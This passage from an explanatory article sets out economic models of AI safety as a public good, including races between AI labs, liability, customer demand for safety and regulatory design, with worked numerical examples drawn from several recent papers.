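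They also argue that if a lab delays a release for more testing, it risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Several leading labs have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term. Their report makes no policy recommendations.

Delaying a release can cost a lab a lot of money. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a comment that criticised the US government for restricting access to frontier models. According to the comment, labs recover a significant part of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up some of that time. The comment opposed government delays, but a lab deciding whether to spend another week on tests that mainly protect outsiders faces the same loss.

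This explains why labs would undersupply some kinds of safety, but not by how much, and opinion surveys cannot tell us the amount. An AI researcher who wants society to do more safety research may want larger public grants and think that labs already do their share. An economist can recognise an externality without knowing a lab's budget, and a member of the public who wants AI to slow down may be worried about jobs. Even if they all agreed that labs do too little, their answers would not show how much harm another million dollars of safety work would prevent. Surveys are better evidence of which policies people would accept.

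### Best shots and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three types in 1983, and Scott Barrett later used similar ones to analyse cooperation between countries:

- With a *best-shot* good, only the largest effort counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, a second attempt adds nothing.
- With a *summation* good, every effort adds to the total. Each country's cut in carbon emissions helps by its own amount.
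- With a *weakest-link* good, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall, and the sea comes in over the lowest one.

Suppose six labs put 9, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety, and a government can pay for two more units at one of them. Where it should spend the money depends on the type of good:

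| Type | Level of safety now | Two more units at the leading lab | Two more units at the last lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Summation | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot problem. Once one team has found a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, the others can copy it. The government can therefore fund the most promising team or offer a prize, and pay for the result to be open to all, without needing every lab to take part. One country might do this alone, as in Olson's privileged groups. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes act this way over AI safety, but warn that uncoordinated action could also intensify a race.

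Preventing a rogue release, meaning the release of a dangerous model by a lab that skipped the precautions, is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose five careful labs each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year and a sixth has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 24 per cent. Removing all risk from the five careful labs would still leave 20 per cent. Bringing the sixth up to their standard would cut the total to about 6 per cent. (In a pure weakest-link good, the careful labs' extra effort would achieve nothing at all.)

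A grant to the leading lab does little to improve safety at that sixth lab. The remedy is a minimum standard for every lab, with inspections and perhaps help for those that cannot meet it. The standard also has to apply across borders. Blomquist and colleagues recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

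Hirshleifer found that free riding is usually a milder problem with weakest-link goods than with best-shot ones. A landowner who lets his section of the wall sink floods his own fields, however high his neighbors build theirs. If all the labs valued safety equally, each would have a reason to match the others, much as in an assurance game. But a lab that cares less about the danger, or does not believe in it, sets the level of safety for everyone.

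A new safety technique has to be discovered only once, but it prevents a rogue release only if the least careful lab uses it. Public research funding can produce the technique without getting that lab to use it. Incident records are closer to a summation good, since each report adds to what the labs know. A government would therefore want reports from as many labs as possible.

Blomquist and colleagues conclude that treating AI safety as a global public good helps explain why firms and countries supply too little of it, but that the idea has political drawbacks. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can weaken the pressure on the few companies and governments that create most of the risk. A company that expects to have to share its discoveries may invest less in making them. Poorer countries may fear that safety rules will slow their own development. The paper recommends separating safety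 work from capabilities work where possible, sharing results without exposing security secrets, and preserving firms' incentive to invest, but it does not propose specific regulations. It also recommends matching the remedy to the problem, since an international agreement is a waste of effort where a single firm can do the job.

### Would a catastrophe not ruin the firm too?

Critics of regulation can reply that the head of an AI lab, unlike the owner of Pigou's polluting factory, is exposed to the harm the business might cause. A catastrophe on the scale that regulators worry about would destroy the company and its shareholders' money, and it might kill its leaders and their children along with everyone else. These leaders also understand the models better than any official. On this view, they will take any precaution they think is worthwhile, and a regulator who knows less should not overrule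 them.

The trouble is that the firm bears only a small share of the loss. Suppose that everything the firm and its leaders would lose in a catastrophe that killed everybody, their own lives included, is worth $1 trillion to them. Value the lives of the world's 8 billion people at just $1 million each, and the total loss is $8,000 trillion. The firm's share is one part in 8,000. Now consider a precaution, perhaps a few weeks' delay, that costs the firm $1 billion:

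| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Worth to the firm | Worth to everyone | Does the firm pay $1 billion? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $80 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $800 billion | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $8 billion | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | $80 million | No | No |

The firm pays for the precaution only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 1,000, but the precaution is worth having for the world as a whole if it cuts the risk by more than one in 8 million. The objection holds for reductions above one in 1,000. For reductions between the two figures, self-interest leads the firm to skip a worthwhile precaution, even though its leaders know the odds exactly and would die in the catastrophe.

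Leaders may care about other people. If they gave the rest of the world's losses just 1 per cent of the weight they give their own, they would pay for any precaution that cut the risk by more than about one in 81,000. That is a big improvement, and probably the best argument in the labs' defence, but leaders would still forgo a wide range of worthwhile precautions.

The firm has even less incentive to prevent disasters that its leaders would survive. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and causes $20 trillion of damage. Because it is judgment-proof, it can lose at most $1 trillion, a twentieth of the damage, and it would lose no more if the damage were ten times as large. This would be true even without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger that a lab imposes on others as a reason to race separate from its discounting of the future and the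 contest for the prize.

The objection also depends on the leaders judging the danger correctly. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, so well-informed people can honestly reach very different estimates. If six labs each act on their own estimate, the most optimistic lab sets the level of risk for everyone, even if the other five are rightly cautious.

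Self-interest is a good safeguard when the danger is large and obvious and the remedy is cheap. A lab doesn't need a law to stop it from releasing a model that its own staff expect to kill them. It also doesn't need much outside pressure to prevent failures that would mainly hurt the lab itself, such as the theft of its trade secrets or a fault that drives away its customers. Regulation adds more when a precaution is expensive for the lab and removes only a small part of a very large risk, or when the victims are strangers who cannot make the lab compensate them.

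## Models of AI companies racing each other

Suppose three labs are competing to build a very powerful AI system. Each has a stake of 100 that a catastrophe would destroy, and the lab that ends up leading the market wins a prize worth 50. If one lab speeds up, the risk of catastrophe rises by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 2 for that lab and 6 for the three together. Its chance of winning the prize rises by 10 points, an expected gain of 5, and each rival's chance falls by 5 points.

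| Number of rivals that speed up | Change for a lab that holds back | Change for a lab that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −9 | −6 |

In every row the lab does better by 3 if it speeds up, so all three speed up. Each lab then has the same chance of the prize as before, but the risk has risen by 6 points and each lab is 6 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it hurts the labs themselves, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

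This race requires both the prize and the shared danger. Without the prize, a lab would only lose 2 by speeding up. If a lab had to bear the full loss of 6 itself, it would not speed up for a gain of 5. Every lab would also hold back out of self-interest if each lab's extra speed added more than 5 points of risk. The race is therefore most damaging when the added risk is just under 5 points. At 4.9 points per lab, all three labs speed up and each loses 14.7.

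### More competitors, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of AI races that later models build on. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. Teams also feel some degree of enmity towards each other, and at full enmity a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If skill ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With two teams at half that enmity, the chance is zero.

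AI labs have limited staff and computing power, so whatever they use for speed they cannot use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model around this trade-off. Firms compete to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting them into safety makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

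The model also has a critical market size, below which each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. To see how that can be rational, suppose AGI has an even chance of ending in disaster. Success is worth 80 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while disaster costs every firm 100. Building AGI first has an expected value of −10, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it otherwise, staying out has an expected value of −50, so the firm does better by building it first. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why heads of AI companies warn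 of catastrophe while spending billions on AI, though it doesn't prove that they believe the warnings.

The same critical size determines what happens if each firm has more to spend. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford to spend more on safety as well as on speed, and beyond the critical size they make it more dangerous. A government that limits computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested several other policies and found that each can help in some circumstances:

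- Merging firms, or otherwise reducing their number, weakens the pressure to cut corners.
- A firm that can convincingly commit itself to caution leads its rivals to slow down as well.
- A public project that puts safety ahead of speed offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. An established lab seeking protection from newcomers would ask for the same thing, so this advice is hard to tell apart from regulatory capture. Customers would also lose some of the low prices and variety that competition normally brings.

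### Can labs slow down without a government?

The labs in the three-lab example can't react to one another, whereas real labs can watch their competitors for years and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most direct formal answer so far to the question of when two profit-maximising firms that can react to each other would slow down without government intervention.

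Each firm can change how fast its technology advances at any time, from a complete pause to racing at full speed. Its profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Safety, which might mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, improves at its own steady speed, which is slower than a racing firm's. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm is ahead, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

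The simplest version has one fixed rate of disaster, λ, whenever technology is ahead of safety. Let α be the yearly growth in profits that a racing firm gets from its own progress, and β the smaller yearly loss that a racing rival causes it. Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of racing speed, and r the rate at which firms discount future profits. If two level firms pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the chance of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. For each unit of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth:

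Both pace: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Both race: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth more if it has the smaller denominator, which simplifies to:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The two firms therefore prefer pacing together only if the yearly rate of disaster is higher than the extra yearly growth. If racing adds 20 percentage points a year to growth, they still prefer to race when the disaster rate is 15 per cent a year.

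A firm loses more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. The rival's progress lowers the firm's payoff by β either way, so by pacing the firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β). Racing remains the best reply to racing until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the levels of risk into three regions. For illustration, let α be 30 per cent a year, β 20 per cent, r 15 per cent and g one half. The cutoffs are then 5 and 15 per cent a year. The values in the table are in years of current profit.

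| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Only racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Only pacing |

If the risk of disaster is 2 per cent a year, the chance of one within twenty years is about a third, and both firms still prefer to race. Neither wants an agreement, so there is no coordination failure to fix by helping them reach one. At this level of risk, the case for regulation depends entirely on losses to people outside the firms, which the model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some of those losses into account.

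At 10 per cent the firms are in an assurance game. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing, so no regulator has to fine anyone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, reports that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," which is equally consistent with an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

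At 20 per cent, it is no longer stable for both firms to race. A firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more to it than the lead it loses.

All this assumes that the firms' technology starts close to the level of safety. If it is already far ahead, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With the figures above and a disaster rate of 10 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety needed less than about 3.2 years to catch up, but would do better to keep racing if it needed longer. Firms that could have agreed to slow down early may therefore no longer benefit from doing so later.

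Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6, and pacing would be the only stable outcome at a disaster rate of 10 per cent. A government could therefore help to slow the race by funding safety research, without setting any limit on the labs. But if the danger starts at zero and rises steadily as technology pulls ahead of safety, racing remains stable at some levels of danger however fast safety research goes.

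### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals see a lab's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which nobody outside the firm can observe it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead, so the first firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

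The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the same figures as before and a disaster rate of 6 per cent a year, pacing is stable only if rivals see new capabilities within about a year. At 10 per cent, the lag can be nearly six years, because a race is so dangerous that a secret head start hardly makes up for it. If the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff, openness doesn't help, since the firms would rather race anyway. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be stable however long the lag.

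Labs could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators see internal models before release. The paper suggests embedding staff from an organisation such as METR, which measures the abilities of AI models. A private evaluator can do this without government involvement as long as every lab lets it in and trusts its reports.

Fast information can also tempt a firm to delay stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and a firm that stops after its rival keeps a small lead. If each firm can quickly learn that the other has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait. The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other, because each thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until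 disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At an intermediate level of trust, more openness can first destroy the agreement to stop early and then, once detection is fast enough, restore it.

Even with instant information and full trust, competition can lead firms to develop the technology further than a single firm would. Fudenberg and Koh show that the more advanced firm stops somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the further point where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to quit.

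### How much slower would a common rule be?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tried to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. The model covers a dangerous period of development, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

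| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the racing row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and imposed the 50 per cent share. Gan then set the strength of the contest for the prize so that self-interested labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, and how much a common rule would change, but it cannot show that labs do race this fast or that AI is this dangerous. The unlimited rule nearly halts capability research at first, and the labs get through the period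 in less than six years only because their computing power doubles every six months.

In this model, delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it cuts the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 per cent, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it requires a cut of 0.75 per cent. It would also fall behind its rivals, which raises the threshold to 8.3 per cent.

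It is tempting to conclude that the contest causes nearly all of the excess risk, but the answer depends on which cause one removes first. The three-lab example shows why. Taking away the prize stops that race completely, and so does making each lab bear the full 6. Whichever remedy comes first gets all the credit. Gan removed the contest and the sharing of risk in both orders, once with the 75 per cent scenario and once with a milder one of 25 per cent:

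| Share of the extra risk due to the contest | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the milder scenario, then, shared risk does slightly more damage than the contest. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, labs in the model never choose a 50 per cent research share, however strong the contest, because their wish for earlier profits is enough to push them above it. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these cover more futures than a fast takeoff. The model's figures for the contest are therefore unreliable for anyone who accepts estimates that low.

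One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the unlimited rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize is small enough, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's commitment, but in both models somebody has to make the commitment believable. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last in Gan's model, because each would gain by breaking it.

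In the model, audits reduce the danger without slowing the race. If auditors got every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the computing power from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, which is a large benefit, but with the same share for safety and a common rule on speed it would be 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, audits safety but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. This prediction follows from the model's set-up, since an audit does not change each lab's reward for arriving early. The size of the labs' response is less reliable, because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers along the way,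 whereas real labs would lose revenue by neglecting them.

The labs slow to the coordinated pace only if they are bound by a common rule or immediately publish every discovery about capabilities. Publishing ends the contest because no lab can get ahead, and each lab's research then moves all three forward together. A lab that slows down therefore delays everyone's profits and reduces everyone's risk in the same proportion, so it weighs profit against risk as the group would. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. Any of these would weaken the effect.

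The common rule in these calculations maximises the labs' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out customers, who would wait up to 51 months longer for better AI, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

### Where the models disagree

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that greater danger stops the race, but Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the earlier example, a firm gets −10 by building AGI first and −50 by letting a rival build it. If the loss from a disaster rises from 100 to 1,000, those payoffs fall to −460 and −500. The firm is still 40 better off going first, because it suffers the same loss whoever causes the disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which labs deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

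The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how a rival responds when a lab holds back. In Tan's model, the rival goes ahead anyway, so a lab that waits gives up the prize and avoids none of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival can see the lab slow down and may do the same. Tan also describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in that model choose before the race starts, while those in Tan's are already racing.

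Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. This assumption doesn't fit today's market well if rivals do catch up within a few months of each release. It might fit the last stage of a race to AGI, when a small lead could become permanent. Labs may therefore find it easier to agree on restraint now than later.

The models also give different results on whether it is safer for labs to know how far the others have got. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams at full enmity and skill between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know each other's and their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces part of this result to an extreme assumption, that the smallest lead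 guarantees victory. Labs that learn they are close will take less care over safety, but those that learn they are far apart can take more. If luck plays a large enough part in who wins, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than having each lab know only its own.

In both of these models, each lab chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to what it learns about a rival's conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep choosing over time, and information lets a firm check that its rival is still pacing. Reports on whether labs are keeping to an agreed speed might therefore help a regulator more than a public ranking of who is ahead.

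More labs usually mean more danger. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 81 per cent with four, assuming that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with every lab up to five. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

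*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms, which makes agreement look easier than it would be among six. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A firm therefore cannot gain time by neglecting its own safety work, which is how teams win in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Both firms in that model also know the true rate of disaster, whereas the heads of real labs disagree about it. In the illustration with cutoffs of 5 and 15 per cent, suppose one firm believes the rate is 2 per cent a year and the other believes it is 10. The first firm wants to race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both pace, but it knows the first will race, so its best choice is to race too. Inspecting each other's models would not change this. For both to pace, they would need either evidence about the danger good enough to change the first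 firm's mind or a rule that binds it anyway.

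## Models of customer demand for safety and of regulation

The race models largely leave out customers, who pay for safety whenever an unsafe product costs them money. A separate group of models covers how much safety customer demand produces and what happens when a government adds rules.

### What business customers pay for

In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, the customers might be travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one provider's language model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The agency will therefore pay the provider more for a safer model or train the model further on its own data.

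Competition strengthens this motive. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. If six agencies offer services that are fairly close substitutes (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1), and accidents halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas give each agency twice the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This is also about 9 per cent more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains from trade, though that sum leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always mean more safety, because an agency with low profits has less to invest.

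In the basic version, the provider bears no accident costs and earns only what it can bargain for. If it gets half the gain from each deal through a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its general-purpose data grows with the square root of the quantity, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies do some safety training themselves, they make up the difference, each paying separately for work the provider could have done once for all six. This duplication wastes money but leaves their models just as safe. If the agencies do no training of their own, the shortfall makes their models less safe.

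Tsoy's model covers harms that affect the firm using the AI, such as offensive replies, unqualified advice, and failures that bring bad publicity or a fine. It counts harm to anyone else only if that harm costs the firm money. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it has no bearing on the dangers that worry regulators most.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Customers cannot reward safety until someone knows whether a product is safe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. Testing may miss a fault, but release shows for certain whether the product is safe, and a firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. The firm that releases first keeps the larger share of the market if its product is safe.

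Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods when it has no competitors, and an unsafe one costs its maker 500. A product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, so releasing one untested loses an average of 20 in the first period. Testing takes one period and, in this example, catches every fault. A firm that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market after a rival enters, and firms that release at the same time split profits and liabilities equally.

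| Expected profit for a firm that … | Unrelated technologies | Identical technologies |
|---|---|---|
| tests, and its rival tests too | 48 | 40 |
| releases untested while its rival tests | 47 | 44 |
| releases untested, and its rival does too | 38 | 30 |
| tests while its rival releases untested | 29 | 16 |

With unrelated technologies this is an assurance game, and both firms may release early for fear of missing out. If the technologies are identical, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms release without testing. In that case, if one firm's product is safe, so is its rival's, which makes competition in the second period more likely and a head start more valuable. Labs build their models in similar ways, so the identical-technology case in the right-hand column may be more realistic.

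Similar technology can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the technologies are still identical, but the chance of a fault is 25 per cent, tests catch only 70 per cent of faults, and the first firm keeps only 60 per cent of the market. If one firm releases, the other learns at no cost whether its own product is safe. The firm that releases loses 5 on average, and the one that waits gains 30. Each firm makes 12.5 if both release and about 5.6 if both wait. Each firm earns more by waiting whatever its rival does, so neither releases first.

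That outcome is bad for the firms but not necessarily for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would harm society very badly, welfare is highest if neither firm releases without testing, unless later profits and benefits count for much more than present ones. Early release is the more worrying error, and it becomes more likely as the head start grows.

Choi and colleagues' result on liability gives some support to both sides of the regulation debate. A single firm times its release correctly if it pays D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is what consumers gain for each unit of the firm's profit. If the harm is 1,000 and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is 500. Charging the full 1,000 would make the firm too cautious, because the firm ignores the consumers' gain. But with two firms, each still wants to release first, even under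 the right liability. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

### Slower adoption and learning by use

Withdrawing a product after one bad period does not help if the damage is permanent. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked how fast society should adopt a powerful technology while still learning about its dangers. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

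Suppose a technology is worth 10 to society this year and 100 in later years if it is harmless. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it does 300 of irreversible damage. Researchers will know by next year whether it is dangerous.

| | Adopt now | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 28 | 80 | 52 |
| Fast growth (later benefit 200, damage 600) | 48 | 160 | 112 |

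Waiting is better in both rows because it gives up one year's benefit but avoids all the damage. Adopting now still has a positive expected value in both, and an impatient investor might check only that. Faster growth raises the later stakes without raising the loss from waiting. If society could abandon a dangerous technology after losing only 30, adopting now would be worth 82, slightly more than waiting.

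Firms that do not bear all the damage from a new technology will adopt it too quickly. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best results might come from taxing machine learning and limiting its use in particular sectors.

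The case for waiting assumes that people will learn about the harms without using AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that they may discover the harms only by using it, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. In the example with ordinary growth, if society learned nothing during a year of waiting, it would face the same gamble next year with 10 less to gain, and waiting would be worth only 20. By contrast, a trial in a tenth of the economy that revealed the danger would be worth about 75, far more than either full adoption or waiting without learning anything.

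### Why liability may not stop an optimist

If trials are valuable, a government could let developers choose the size of their trials and make them pay for any harm they cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this works when developers and the public agree about the danger, but fails when developers are more optimistic than the public.

A product might be worth 100 to each user, while every licence sold does a little harm to each of 100 people, including the developer. The product is worth releasing if the harm is at most 1 per person. The public expects a harm of 2 per person, or 200 per licence, so it would rather not have the product. The developer expects a harm of 0.5 per person. Even if the law makes it pay for all the harm, it expects each licence to cost it 50 and sells it for 100. If the public was right, the developer will regret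 the release only after the harm has happened.

A tax set in advance on the public's estimate would stop the sale by charging the developer 198 per licence for the harm to the other 99 people. The problem arises earlier, at the testing stage, because a developer that expects good results gains more from a test and so wants a bigger one. In one version of the model, a developer that puts the ratio of the test's benefits to its costs at twice the regulator's figure will test on four times as many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on what the developer privately believes, but a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

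Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set limits instead of prices. When the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of people in the test, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal based on the results. It uses its own estimate of the danger throughout and never needs the developer's. Financial regulators already run similar "sandboxes", where firms try new services on a limited group of customers.

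A defender of the labs would object that the model defines the best outcome by the public's beliefs, which the regulator shares. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the public. If a developer is optimistic because it knows more, the same policy keeps a good product off the market. The policy also needs more reliable tests than labs have now.

In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues gave liability a larger role. They found that when testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers are judgment-proof. Neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself.

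### When a weak rule makes things worse

A government must also decide which firm to regulate, since hospitals and banks usually adapt a model that another firm built. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the use of a model, and not the underlying model, can reduce safety.

In the simplest version, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist then adapts it. Each can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. Safer products sell better, so revenue equals the final level of safety. If the two firms split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

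| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because the specialist will not make up for what the developer leaves out. Under a requirement of 0.40, the developer can invest nothing, knowing that the law will force the specialist to meet the requirement. The developer then loses 0.05 in revenue but saves about 0.06 in costs. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety in this way.

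A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules on both firms achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than no rule. Each firm would like to promise more safety if the other did the same, but without a law the specialist could save money by breaking its promise after the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

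They proved that in every version of this simple model where the firms share revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires, and in simulations they found the same effect when firms also invest in performance. Tsoy found no backfiring in a model where a minimum standard for the business customers has no effect if they already exceed it, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using stylised costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The effect may therefore be rarer than the proof suggests. Even in Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the firms would provide without it.

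### How much safety is worth buying

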